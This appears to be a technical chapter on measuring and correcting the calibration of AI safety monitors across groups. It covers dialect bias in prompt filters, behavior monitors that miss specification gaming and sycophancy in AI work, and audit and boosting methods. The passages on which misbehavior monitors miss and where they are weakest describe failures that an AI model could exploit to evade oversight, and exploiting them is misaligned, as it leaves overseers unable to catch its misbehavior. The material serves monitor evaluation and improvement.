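Dialects can cause similar problems within one language. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, studied filters that check prompts for image generators. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard American English and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five other dialects. An open-source filter called NSFW-T flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American Vernacular English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell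 by 7.5 percentage points for Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service instead missed more of the harmful prompts in Jamaican English, catching 25.4% of them compared with 30.0% in standard English.

A filter might react this way to any unfamiliar text, so the researchers compared the effect of dialect with the effect of typos. They converted each prompt to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and measured the distance between the original and its dialect version. They then added random typos to the original until its embedding had moved equally far, and repeated this with five sets of typos.

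The typos changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point, so unfamiliarity in this sense does not explain the 28-point increase for Chicano English. But it may explain much of the effect of dialect on OpenAI's service. Typos matched to Jamaican English lowered the share of harmful prompts the service caught by 2.8 points, more than half of the 4.6-point drop for the dialect itself.

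Typos are an imperfect comparison because they can garble the words a filter detects. In one example, they cut the score of a harmful prompt about a "grotesque, fleshy monster" from 0.77 to 0.13. The rewriting could also add suspicious words. When a skateboarder's "dynamic jump trick" became "a sick jump trick and stuff", the score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. No native speakers checked the prompts, so some of the effect may come from inaccuracies in how GPT-5.4 imitates these communities' writing.

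The paired design of the dialect study by Kim and colleagues allows an inference about calibration, which the study did not measure. NSFW-T's average score was higher in Chicano English than in standard English, by 0.23 on harmless prompts and 0.05 on harmful ones. Over all the prompts, the average rises by about 0.14, while the share that is harmful stays the same. The average score must therefore be wrong by at least 0.07 in at least one of the two dialects. On these prompts, the filter cannot be multiaccurate for both dialects with a tolerance below 0.07.

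The researchers also retrained the language model underlying NSFW-T to test whether the training data caused the difference in false positives between dialects. When they trained it only on standard English, its false-positive rate in the other dialects differed from the standard rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When 1% of the training prompts were in other dialects, the difference was about 0.1 points. This suggests that a small amount of dialect data can greatly reduce the difference. But the training and test prompts came from the same sources, and the retrained filter classified nearly all of them correctly, so the prompts people actually write may be much harder to classify.

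Safeguards sometimes work worse in English than in other languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models refuse harmful requests, not whether monitors detect them. Of 61 combinations of model and sampling settings, 22 failed most often in English, including all 16 that used Grok models and all four that used DeepSeek. A developer who gave extra scrutiny only to languages with little training data would miss this pattern.

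### Reading a raw gap

A difference in error rates between two groups can reflect what the test set contains. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) had four language models classify the English HateCheck statements. One, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people, but no more than 3.6% of those about any other group.

Wang and Song then looked only at sentences that HateCheck repeats for seven groups, with just the group's name changed. On the 96 harmless ones, the model's false-positive rate for Black people was 3.6 points above the average for the other six groups (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8). Eight of the 13 original false positives were reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. HateCheck includes them for only some groups.

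The model Hy4 Preview also missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than identically worded statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. When Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that explicitly covers sex, Hy4's gap fell only to 6.7 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

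These comparisons separate two possible causes. A model may react to a group's name, or it may have trouble with a kind of language that is more common in statements about that group. Fixing the first problem requires training on matched sentences about different groups, while a developer could address the second by adding examples of reclaimed slurs to the training data.

The raw gap still matters to the people affected. If a monitor often flags reclaimed slurs, people who use them will have more of their harmless messages blocked, whatever the cause. Multicalibration also concerns a group's inputs as they are, including their differences in wording. Measuring either the raw gap or multicalibration therefore requires a realistic mix of inputs. HateCheck set its number of reclaimed slurs to test for a known weakness, so the 10.4% figure is not an estimate of how often the model would wrongly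 flag real messages about Black people.

Wang and Song measured error rates by group, but not calibration. They also collected the models' reported confidence, which for one model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, was at least 90% in 84% of its mistakes. Average confidence in mistakes did not differ systematically between groups. Calibration could still differ, because it also depends on how often the models were right at the same level of confidence.

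The gap between the best and worst of several groups should also be read with caution, because chance alone almost always produces one. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with 100 test cases each and a true error rate of 10% in every language. The gap between the highest and lowest observed rates averaged 9.2 percentage points. With 400 cases per language, it was still 4.6 points.

They applied the same reasoning to their own results by shuffling outcomes between languages. For the larger Qwen3Guard model, the gap in false-positive rates was 11.2 points, slightly less than the 11.6 expected by chance. The gap in miss rates was 68.6 points, far more than the 23.5 expected by chance. The 23.5-point figure is so high because each language's hateful statements come from only about 20 sentence templates, and a model tends to get all versions of a template right or all of them wrong.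 A test set with 140 statements may therefore provide little more information than one with 20.

### Behavior monitors and probes

The most detailed comparison of behavior monitors by type of misbehavior also reports error rates. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 examples of AI work, half of which contained misbehavior. Each bad example has a harmless counterpart for the same task, so a monitor cannot do well simply by learning which tasks look suspicious.

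The benchmark covers safety and permission violations, such as insecure code; sycophancy and bias, such as accepting a user's wrong answer; and specification gaming, or exploiting a loophole in how a task is scored. To exclude ordinary mistakes from the sycophancy examples, the researchers kept only cases in which a model first answered correctly, then switched to a wrong answer when a hint suggested it. For specification gaming, two experts had to agree that the model was exploiting a loophole. Real cases are often less clear-cut, so the monitors might do worse in practice.

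Miss rates ranged from below 10% for the best monitors to about 70% for the worst, and monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. Safety and permission violations were the easiest to detect. Prompting the monitors to quote evidence caught more of these violations but also flagged much more harmless work. For sycophancy, the monitors missed many cases and raised few false alarms. Prompting for evidence helped little there, probably because no single passage shows the problem. Results for specification gaming were between these extremes and varied widely between models.

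Yang and colleagues then tried to improve a small open model, Qwen3-4B, by training it on examples of misbehavior. Training on insecure code cut its miss rate for insecure code from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms, but the trained model missed 86% of specification gaming in code. After training on all 153,581 examples, the model still missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training. Training on sycophancy in question answering produced low miss rates for almost every category, but only because the model flagged 64% to 93% of harmless work, depending on the category.

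A developer who tested only on the kind of misbehavior used in training would have thought the first of these monitors almost perfect. But the results do not show whether any of the monitors is calibrated, because each output only yes or no, without a probability. The results are also grouped by type of misbehavior, which an operator knows only after finding it. To check calibration, the operator would have to group the work by something known in advance, such as whether the task is coding or question answering.

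Studies of activation probes have also compared error rates across different sources of traffic. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs worked poorly on long ones, a serious weakness for a system like Gemini, whose users may submit whole documents or codebases. Changing the probes' design helped with long inputs, but handling other kinds of traffic also required more varied training data.

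The cyber misuse probe that Alfano and colleagues built shows why such differences are hard to interpret. Its false-positive rate was about ten times lower on the separate collection of ordinary coding work than on test data similar to its training data. The scores might mean different things in the two settings, but a perfectly calibrated probe could produce the same result if harmless sessions in the test data look more like attacks, for example because they involve security tools.

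The separate collection cannot be used to estimate how often the probe's flags on ordinary coding work would be right. That depends on how many of the programmers are attackers, and all of the collection's sessions are harmless.

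## Measuring calibration within groups

To measure calibration within groups, an analyst labels a sample of the monitor's traffic, computes an error for each group, and usually reports the largest. There is no agreed metric for this error, and Derhake, Devic and colleagues note in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* that practitioners have little guidance on choosing one. The choice matters because the same miscalibration can look large by one metric and small by another, and some metrics mostly measure noise when groups are small.

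### Three metrics

The simplest metric is worst-group ECE. The analyst sorts each group's scores into bins, computes an ECE for the group just as for a whole dataset, and takes the largest:

worst-group ECE = max over groups g of Σₘ (n_gm / n_g) · |rate_gm − score_gm|

Here n_g is the number of inputs in group g, and n_gm, rate_gm and score_gm describe the part of the group in bin m. Dividing by the group's own size keeps errors in small groups visible. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) warns that these errors can look negligible when divided by the size of the whole sample, as in some definitions of multiaccuracy and multicalibration.

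Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, square the errors. Their metric is the group average squared calibration error, or gASCE:

gASCE(g) = Σᵥ Pr(s = v | g) · (v − Pr(y = 1 | s = v, g))²

The sum runs over every score v that the monitor gives. Squaring is useful because the Brier score equals the squared calibration error plus the variance in outcomes among inputs with the same score. In the earlier example, chemistry conversations had a score of 0.30 and a true misuse rate of 0.10. Their Brier score is 0.13, of which 0.04 is calibration error and 0.09 is variance. Changing the score to 0.10 would remove the calibration error and lower the Brier score to 0.09.

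Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, avoid bins altogether. They sort a group's inputs by score and add up the differences between outcome and score over every possible stretch of the list. The largest total in either direction, divided by the size of the group, is the group's cumulative gap:

D_g = max over p ≤ q of |Σᵢ (yᵢ − sᵢ)| / n_g, with i running from p to q

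The table shows all three metrics for the chemistry conversations and for the agent tasks from the earlier example, in which scores of 0.2 and 0.8 had true rates of 0.4 and 0.6.

| | ECE | gASCE | Cumulative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry conversations | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Agent tasks | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Every score is off by 0.20 in both groups, but the cumulative gap is half as large for the agent tasks. Their low scores are too low and their high scores are too high, so the errors cancel when summed across the full range, and the largest running total includes errors from only one end. The metric therefore tends to understate overconfidence when scores are too extreme at both ends.

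### Why bins matter

Suppose a developer retrains the classifier that gave every conversation a score of 0.30, and the scores change to 0.299 for chemistry and 0.301 for computer security. The true rates are still 0.10 and 0.50. The ECE is 0.199 if a bin boundary at 0.30 separates the two topics, but zero if both fall in a bin from 0.25 to 0.35, because their errors cancel. The choice of bins can change the ECE in the same way within any group that mixes two kinds of input.

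Narrower bins would separate more of these errors, but they also add noise. With one input per bin, the observed rate in each bin is either 0 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated monitor with scores around 0.3 would have an ECE of about 0.42. Splitting the data into groups first makes this worse because each bin then holds fewer inputs. Detommaso and colleagues note that a group may have very few inputs at a given score, which makes estimates of the true rate inaccurate.

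The cumulative gap covers every interval of scores at once, so the analyst doesn't have to choose bins. But it can still jump when scores barely change. In the example, it is zero if all the scores are exactly 0.30 (counting tied scores together) and about 0.10 after the retraining.

Derhake and colleagues study metrics based on how far the scores would have to move to become calibrated. They prove that no finite sample is always enough to measure the distance to the nearest perfectly multicalibrated monitor, because that distance can depend on the exact true probability for a single input. They propose a smoothed version that avoids this problem.

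### Why the worst group is often noise

A perfectly calibrated monitor will rarely have a cumulative gap of exactly zero, because the labels vary by chance. The size of this noise depends on the scores and the number of inputs:

σ_g = √(Σᵢ sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)) / n_g

If the monitor is calibrated, the gap averages at most about 1.6 times σ_g. For ten inputs that all score 0.5, σ_g is 0.16, so chance alone can produce an average gap of up to about 0.25. For 10,000 such inputs, the limit on the average gap is 0.008. The largest gap over many groups will therefore tend to come from a tiny group whose labels differ from its scores by chance.

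Using survey data from 134,094 California households, Guy and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a household had a tablet computer. They then measured its calibration in up to 1,000 randomly generated groups, some with as few as ten households. Recalibrating the model reduced the overall calibration gap from 0.057 to 0.004, about what chance would produce, but the largest gap in any group rose from 0.41 to 0.53. In the groups with these largest gaps, the gap expected from noise was about 0.2, and the largest of a thousand gaps should be well above the average for one group. An analyst who relied on the largest gap alone would have concluded that recalibration made the model worse.

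Their solution is to scale each group's gap by its noise before taking the maximum:

M = max over groups g of D_g · (σ_all / σ_g)

where σ_all is the noise for the whole sample. By this measure the error fell from 0.057 to 0.017.

The scaling also shrinks real errors in small groups. In a sample of a million conversations, a group of 1,000 with similar scores has about 32 times as much noise as the whole, so an error of 0.20 in that group contributes only 0.006 to M. This seems reasonable to Guy and colleagues because they expect users to fix the largest problems first and move on to smaller groups later. M is therefore useful for deciding what to work on next, but an operator who needs to know whether the monitor works in Korean should look at the gap for Korean itself.

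### Large errors and clear evidence

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta about correcting scores, distinguishes whether miscalibration is large from whether there is statistical evidence of it. It compares two hypothetical models, each with a cumulative gap of 0.05. The gap is 20 times the noise σ for the first model and twice σ for the second. The first model is clearly miscalibrated, but the second may not be, since a perfectly calibrated model would have an average gap of about 1.6σ. If the scores are all near 0.5, a gap of 0.05 is 20σ in a sample of 40,000 but only 2σ in a sample of 400.

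Tax and colleagues define multicalibration error as the largest value of D_g / σ_g across groups. This measure identifies the group with the strongest evidence of miscalibration, which may not be the most miscalibrated group. If a monitor is miscalibrated at all, the measure also keeps growing with sample size, so evaluators cannot use it to compare monitors tested on samples of different sizes. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which looks for biases in language models that judge other models' answers, reports the error both in noise units and on an absolute scale.

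When misuse is rare, even a tiny calibration error can be overwhelming evidence that a monitor is miscalibrated. Suppose a monitor gives each of 100,000 conversations in one language a score of 0.0001, which predicts about 10 cases of misuse, but reviewers find 100. The calibration error is only 0.0009, which would be easy to overlook in a table. But the language has ten times as much misuse as the monitor predicts, and the gap is about 28 times the standard deviation expected by chance if the scores were calibrated.

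### Searching for groups by predicting errors

An analyst without a list of groups can search for them. Kim and colleagues, who named multiaccuracy, treat the search as a prediction problem. The analyst computes the residual s(x) − y for each labeled input, then trains a simple model h to predict it from the input's features. If the scores are right for every group, nothing about an input should predict its residual. If h predicts it, the inputs with high predictions form a group whose scores are too high on average. The monitor passes the audit if the average of h(x) · (s(x) − y) is at most α, which is the multiaccuracy condition with h in place of a group. The analyst estimates this average on data that h has not seen, because a flexible model will fit some of the noise in its training data.

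Kim and colleagues used two kinds of auditor, decision trees and ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights). When they audited a classifier that predicted gender from photos, the auditor worked better with features from a separate network trained without labels than with the classifier's own internal features. A classifier may discard details that would reveal its mistakes. If so, an auditor that uses the same activations as an activation probe could miss the probe's mistakes.

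In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to predict the outcome, then group inputs that many of the trees treat alike. They fix these groups and test them on a separate sample. Because the groups are formed without using the evaluated model's errors, the same groups can be used to compare several models fairly.

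One test used synthetic data based on an algorithm that selects patients for extra care. The predictions of illness had no detectable error overall, but they were too low for the sickest patients and too high for the rest. Black patients were overrepresented among those whose illness the model underestimated, and there was also a gap between Black and white patients within the same groups. Comparing racial averages could not have separated these two problems.

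In simulations, the method did worse than a method based on one model's residuals when the error was unrelated to the outcome. This weakness matters for monitors, whose errors could depend on dialect, for example. If people who write in different dialects are equally likely to seek harmful help, a forest trained to predict misuse is unlikely to separate them, even if the monitor scores them differently.

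Searching can also be computationally hard. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating a given predictor's multicalibration error can be harder than learning a new multicalibrated predictor.

### Testing whether any group is miscalibrated

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) developed a test for strong calibration in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?* Strong calibration requires scores to be accurate for every possible group. The analyst first chooses a tolerance δ, the largest acceptable error, and can then use the test to look for scores that are too low.

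1. Split the labeled data in two. On one part, train several models to predict the residual y − s from the input's features and its score.
2. Sort the other part by predicted residual, with the largest first.
3. Go down the list, adding up (y − s − δ) times the predicted residual, and note the highest total reached. Do this for each model and keep the best result.
4. Simulate new labels as if the true probability were exactly s + δ for every input, and repeat step 3. After many simulations, conclude that some group is miscalibrated if the real total is higher than 95% of the simulated ones.

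If a group's scores are too low and one of the models detects it, the group's inputs will be near the top of the list, and the total will climb before leveling off. With this sorting, the analyst doesn't have to decide the group's size in advance.

The simulations correct for the search over several models and hundreds of possible cutoffs. Some total will be large by chance in a search that wide, but the simulated labels go through the same search, so chance inflates their totals too. An analyst who picked the worst-looking group and tested it alone on the same data would mistake this chance inflation for evidence.

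Feng and colleagues applied the test, with a tolerance of 0.05, to a toxic-comment classifier and found that the classifier underestimated toxicity. The total rose steadily through the sample, which suggests that the problem was widespread. Apart from the score itself, the most useful feature for finding the errors was whether a comment related to Black identities.

The test can only detect groups that one of the residual models has learned to recognize, although *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), which used it on skin cancer models, describes it as checking all subgroups in the audit data. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, random forests were poor at finding the errors of another random forest, while a different kind of model did better. A fixed tolerance also works poorly for rare misuse. With a tolerance of 0.05, a group with a score of 0.0001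 and a misuse rate of 4% would pass.

Feng's test assumes a fixed sample, but red-teamers and reviewers often choose their next cases based on what they have just found, and stop when they have seen enough. An ordinary significance test fails under these conditions because an analyst who recalculates it after every case will eventually get a significant result even when there is no problem.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual p-value with a running bet against the system. For example, suppose the claim is that a monitor is right at least 90% of the time in every sizable group, and the auditor bets that the rate is 70% in the groups they choose to sample. The auditor starts with 1 unit. Each error multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each correct result multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the claim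 is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however the auditor picks the groups and whenever they stop. Six errors in 20 cases would bring the stake to 21.6, enough to reject the claim.

This method concerns accuracy, not calibration, but it shows how a small audit can support a firm conclusion. The conclusion is much stronger when the audit finds a problem. Zhou and colleagues warn that passing an audit provides little evidence about the system as a whole unless the auditor's strategy was good enough to find a weakness if one existed.

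### What small groups can show

Suppose reviewers label 300 conversations in one language and find no misuse. If the true rate were 1%, this would happen about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. The sample cannot rule out a rate near 1%, even if the monitor gives all these conversations a score of 0.0001. Lowering the upper limit on the misuse rate to 0.01% would take about 30,000 conversations with no misuse.

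False-positive rates have the same problem when a group has few harmless items. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, audited their reconstruction of a published classifier that flags harmful TikTok videos. Software could not identify the language of 74 of the 790 test clips. Only 12 of those 74 were safe, and the classifier wrongly flagged two of them, a false-positive rate of 16.7% with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 45%. For English, it wrongly flagged 4 of 46 safe clips, or 8.7%.

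The difference of 8 percentage points was not significant (p = 0.59), but if the true rates were the ones observed, the test had only about an 11% chance of producing a significant result (its power). To reach 80% power with so few clips, the false-positive rate for the unidentified languages would have to be around 45% to 50%. The result is therefore no evidence that the classifier treats the groups equally.

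Subasi and Chudziak had more data on how much text the classifier cuts off in each language, because they could measure this on both harmful and safe clips. The classifier reads only the first 64 word pieces of a clip's speech and on-screen text, and it splits Vietnamese into more pieces than English. The typical Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text, compared with 76% for English. With this larger sample, the difference was statistically significant, but they did not show that it affected the classifier's decisions.

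They also adjusted for making several comparisons, using the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Such corrections require fewer extra labels than one might expect. Detecting that a score of 0.30 should be 0.20 takes about 150 labeled inputs with that score in the group, for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. If the analyst checks 100 combinations of group and score, and divides the 5% by 100, each combination needs about 370. Having to fill all 100 combinations adds more labeling than the correction does.

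These figures assume that the inputs are independent. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, point out that answers to the same prompt often share a mistake. Their audit of confidence scores therefore compares errors only between different prompts, and checks whether similar answers tend to be wrong in the same direction. Tool calls from one agent session are probably related similarly, like the HateCheck statements that share a template.

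An audit can at least report which groups it could not test. Modenesi and colleagues label a group "untested" if it has fewer than 100 inputs, or if the model's scores imply fewer than ten true cases or fewer than ten harmless ones. For the other groups, they calculate confidence intervals adjusted for the number of groups and state how large an error the data rule out. Readers can then tell a group with no serious error from one with too little data.

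Requiring at least ten expected true cases per group would leave most groups untested when misuse is rare. If a monitor's scores average 1 in 10,000, a group needs 100,000 labeled conversations to reach that threshold. The rule can also exclude groups where the monitor is failing. If the monitor gives each of a group's 1,000 conversations a score of 0.001, the expected number of true cases is one, so the group would go untested even if 200 of the conversations were misuse.

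## Correcting scores group by group

A developer who finds that a monitor's scores are wrong for some groups can retrain the monitor or post-process its scores, which means adjusting them after the monitor produces them. Post-processing doesn't require access to the monitor's weights, so it also works for a classifier rented from another company. The usual methods apply one curve to every score. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Neither can repair the classifier that gave every chemistry and computer security conversation a score of 0.30, because any single curve would still give both topics the same score. To separate them, the adjustment has to use features of the input as well as its score.

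### Patching one group at a time

The simplest multicalibration method is iterative grouped histogram binning. It needs labeled data, a list of groups, and scores rounded to a limited number of levels. It then repeats three steps:

1. For every combination of group and score level, calculate the weighted squared gap μ(v − r)². Here v is the score, r is the observed rate of true cases, and μ is the share of all inputs that are in the group and have that score.
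2. Find the combination with the largest weighted squared gap. If this gap is below a chosen limit, stop.
3. Otherwise, change the score of those inputs from v to r and return to step 1.

In the example, each topic has half of the conversations and a gap of 0.20, so both have a weighted squared gap of 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. The order of the two patches doesn't matter.

| | Chemistry score | Computer security score | Largest weighted squared gap | Brier score |
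|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| After one patch | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| After two patches | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 |

When groups overlap, one patch can make another necessary. Suppose half of each topic's conversations are in Korean, and the developer adds Korean to the list of groups. Among chemistry conversations, the misuse rate is 0.15 in Korean and 0.05 in English. After the first two patches, all of them score 0.10, which is right for chemistry as a whole but too low for those in Korean. The next patch raises the Korean ones to 0.15. The chemistry conversations that still score 0.10 are now all in English, so the chemistry group needs another patch to lower their scores to 0.05.

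The method has now produced the right score for English chemistry conversations, even though that group was never on the list. This doesn't always happen. In the earlier grid of languages and topics, the errors canceled within every listed group, so there would be no gap to correct and the method would stop at once.

The corrected monitor is the original one plus a list of rules to apply in order, such as "if the topic is chemistry and the score is 0.30, change it to 0.10". The original multicalibration algorithm, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, works slightly differently. It takes any sufficiently large combination whose error exceeds the tolerance and shifts all the scores in it by the same amount. It replaces the scores at each level with their average only at the end.

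Both versions depend on how the developer rounds the scores. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) points out that this choice affects how much data such algorithms need. As with the bins used to calculate ECE, finer levels are more precise but noisier. For a monitor of rare misuse, ten equal levels between 0 and 1 would be nearly useless, since scores of 0.0001 and 0.05 would both fall in the lowest one. Levels spaced evenly in log odds would separate them. Rounding also erases the ranking within each level, which matters if reviewers start with the highest scores.

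### Why the patching stops

Since one patch can undo another's work, it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. The proof that it does uses the Brier score. Consider the inputs in a single patch, which all score v and of which a fraction r are true cases. Before the patch, their Brier score is the squared calibration error plus the variance in outcomes:

(v − r)² + r(1 − r)

The patch changes the score from v to r, so the first term disappears. No other input's score changes. The overall Brier score therefore falls by exactly μ(v − r)².

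The Brier score cannot go below zero, and every patch lowers it by at least the chosen limit. With a starting score of 0.21 and a limit of 0.001, there can be at most 210 patches, however many groups are on the list, so the corrected monitor stays fairly compact.

The method's guarantee when it stops depends on μ. With a limit of 0.001, a combination that contains 10% of the traffic can be off by at most 0.10, but one with 0.1% of the traffic can have any error at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this by setting a minimum group size and a tolerance for each combination. Their requirement is more demanding, and halving the tolerance while making the score levels twice as fine raises their upper bound on the number of patches 16-fold.

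The proof also means that correcting scores group by group need not reduce overall accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that if multicalibration changes a predictor's scores substantially, the new scores must be closer to the true probabilities, apart from a small allowance for the tolerance.

However, the fall in the Brier score is exact only for the data used to calculate the patch. On new traffic, a patch based on n labels has an expected squared calibration error of r(1 − r)/n, where r is now the true rate, because the observed rate varies by chance. The patch helps on average only if the original squared gap was larger than this. With 20 labels and a true rate of 0.30, the original score must have been off by more than 0.10. In practice, the gap must be even larger, because a method that always picks the largest observed gap tends to pick combinations with misleading labels.

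Reusing the same labels for many patches makes this worse, since each patch affects which inputs the method examines next. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limits the problem by restricting access to the labels. It submits the current average score for a combination and receives only either confirmation that the score is close enough or a deliberately noisy estimate of the true rate.

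### Searching a large family of groups

Each round of patching checks every group, which is slow when there are many. If a developer describes inputs by 100 yes-or-no features and defines a group for each combination of four features, there are 3,921,225 groups.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a learning algorithm can replace this search. For each score level, the developer labels every input with its residual, the difference between score and outcome, and runs the algorithm to find a rule that correlates with these labels. The algorithm must be a weak agnostic learner: if any rule in the family has a correlation of at least ρ with the labels, it returns a rule with a correlation of at least τ, a smaller positive number. It is agnostic because no rule has to fit the labels perfectly, and weak because τ can be small. The returned rule may lie outside the family, but adjusting the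 scores with it still lowers the squared error, so the process ends.

Conversely, a fast method for multicalibration can be turned into a fast weak agnostic learner. Given labels between −1 and +1, the learner uses the method to produce multicalibrated scores, then predicts +1 wherever the score is positive and −1 elsewhere. If some rule in the family correlates with the labels, the scores must reflect that correlation, so the predictions will correlate with the labels too.

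Computer scientists believe that agnostic learning is hard for many families of rules. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case running time of multicalibration must grow as some fixed power of the number of groups, so no algorithm can handle every rich family of groups quickly.

This does not rule out good results on particular families. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* presents an algorithm that reaches the groups only through a learning routine, without listing them. In practice, developers use ordinary regression or decision trees as that routine, and these aren't guaranteed to find every rule in the family. For example, a monitor's scores could stay wrong for Hindi written in Latin letters if the trees' features don't distinguish it from other text.

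### Multiaccuracy boosting

Kim and colleagues, who gave multiaccuracy its name, developed a cheaper method called Multiaccuracy Boost. It uses their auditor h and repeats these steps:

1. Train the auditor separately on all inputs, on those that originally scored 0.5 or less, and on those that originally scored more than 0.5. Use new labeled data in each round.
2. Keep the version with the largest average of h(x) · (s(x) − y). If that average is at most α, stop.
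3. Multiply the scores by e^(−η·h(x)), where η is a step size, and rescale them so that they remain probabilities. This lowers scores that the auditor predicts are too high and raises those it predicts are too low.

The method fits a few simple regressions per round instead of searching every combination of group and score level, and the developer doesn't need to list any groups. In tests on gender detection, income prediction and a partly synthetic medical task, it improved accuracy for minority groups. The auditor wasn't given data on who belonged to these groups, but other features were correlated with membership.

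The split at 0.5 helps protect groups for which the original classifier was already accurate, since false positives and false negatives can have different causes. It also makes the method somewhat stronger than plain multiaccuracy. In the earlier example, the scores for agent tasks were 0.2 too low at the bottom and 0.2 too high at the top, so the errors averaged out to zero. An auditor that checks low and high scores separately would find both errors. But nearly all of a misuse classifier's scores may be below 0.5, so errors at scores of 0.001 and 0.3 could still cancel. A developer would do better to split the scores near the threshold in use.

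*Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) treats methods of this kind as versions of one algorithm that differ mainly in what information the auditor can use. An auditor that uses only the input's features produces multiaccuracy. If it can also use the current score, it can correct errors at particular score levels and produce multicalibration.

### How MCGrad works

MCGrad, the method that Tax and colleagues developed at Meta, gives the score to a standard machine learning tool, gradient-boosted trees. These are small decision trees trained one after another, each to reduce the errors left by the previous ones. The developer supplies features such as language and topic but no list of groups. The method then works as follows:

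1. Convert the monitor's scores to logits.
2. Train boosted trees to predict the labels from the input's features and its current score. The trees' output is a correction to add to the logit.
3. Multiply all the corrected logits by a constant, usually close to 1, that gives the lowest log loss. Convert them back to probabilities.
4. Calculate the log loss on held-out labels. If it has fallen, start another round from step 2 with the new scores. If it has risen, discard the latest round and stop.
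5. Train again on all the labeled data, using the number of rounds found in step 4.

Log loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the monitor gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Step 3 includes a constant because boosting is designed to take small steps and so tends to correct too little. Without the constant, later rounds would need many trees just to stretch the scores.

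Because the score is included as a feature, a tree can pick out chemistry conversations that score between 0.25 and 0.35, the same kind of set that the patching method corrects. If training fully succeeds, the new scores are right on average in every such set that the trees can describe. But these sets group conversations by their old scores, while calibration requires grouping them by their new ones, so MCGrad repeats the process. Once a round barely changes the scores, the old and new sets are nearly the same, so the scores are approximately multicalibrated.

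Stopping after one round, instead of running the full method for up to 35, more than doubled the multicalibration error on six of eleven public datasets. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, prove that after T rounds, the smallest change between rounds and their bound on multicalibration error in the training data both shrink at least as fast as 1/√T. Halving the bound can therefore take four times as many rounds. Their experiments also confirm that developers need held-out data to decide when to stop, since later rounds can fit noise.

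One of MCGrad's safeguards against noise works poorly for rare misuse. A tree can split off a set of inputs only if the sum of s(1 − s) over the set reaches a minimum, which is 20 by default. If every conversation in a set scores 0.0001, the set needs about 200,000 conversations. The rule prevents the trees from assigning near-zero probabilities based on little data. But like the earlier requirement of ten expected true cases per group, it can exclude a group that the monitor scores far too low. A developer would probably have to lower the minimum and accept more overfitting.

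### Results at Meta and on public data

Tax and colleagues report that hundreds of Meta's production models use MCGrad. In live tests of 27 models on one platform, MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24. For one of the four models they give detailed figures for, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of correct flags over different catch rates, rose from 0.182 to 0.243. The model's Brier score fell only from 0.0117 to 0.0116, as one would expect if true cases are rare.

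On a second platform, MCGrad lowered log loss for 88.7% of 120 models and expected calibration error (ECE) for 86%. The median reduction in ECE was 54%, but ECE rose by at least 7.6% in the worst tenth of models, and by at least 26% in the worst tenth of a later set of 65. Tax and colleagues examined some of the failures and attributed most of them to developers' mistakes, such as using training and test data that clearly came from different populations. Early stopping on held-out data can't prevent this kind of failure if the held-out data also come from the wrong population.

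These results are strong evidence that MCGrad can improve production models, but weaker evidence that it corrects errors in groups, because none of the production figures measures calibration by group. The 120 models also had no earlier calibration step, so a single calibration curve might have achieved part of the improvement. Platt scaling is a fairer comparison on the other platform, but MCGrad can also use the features to improve predictions in general.

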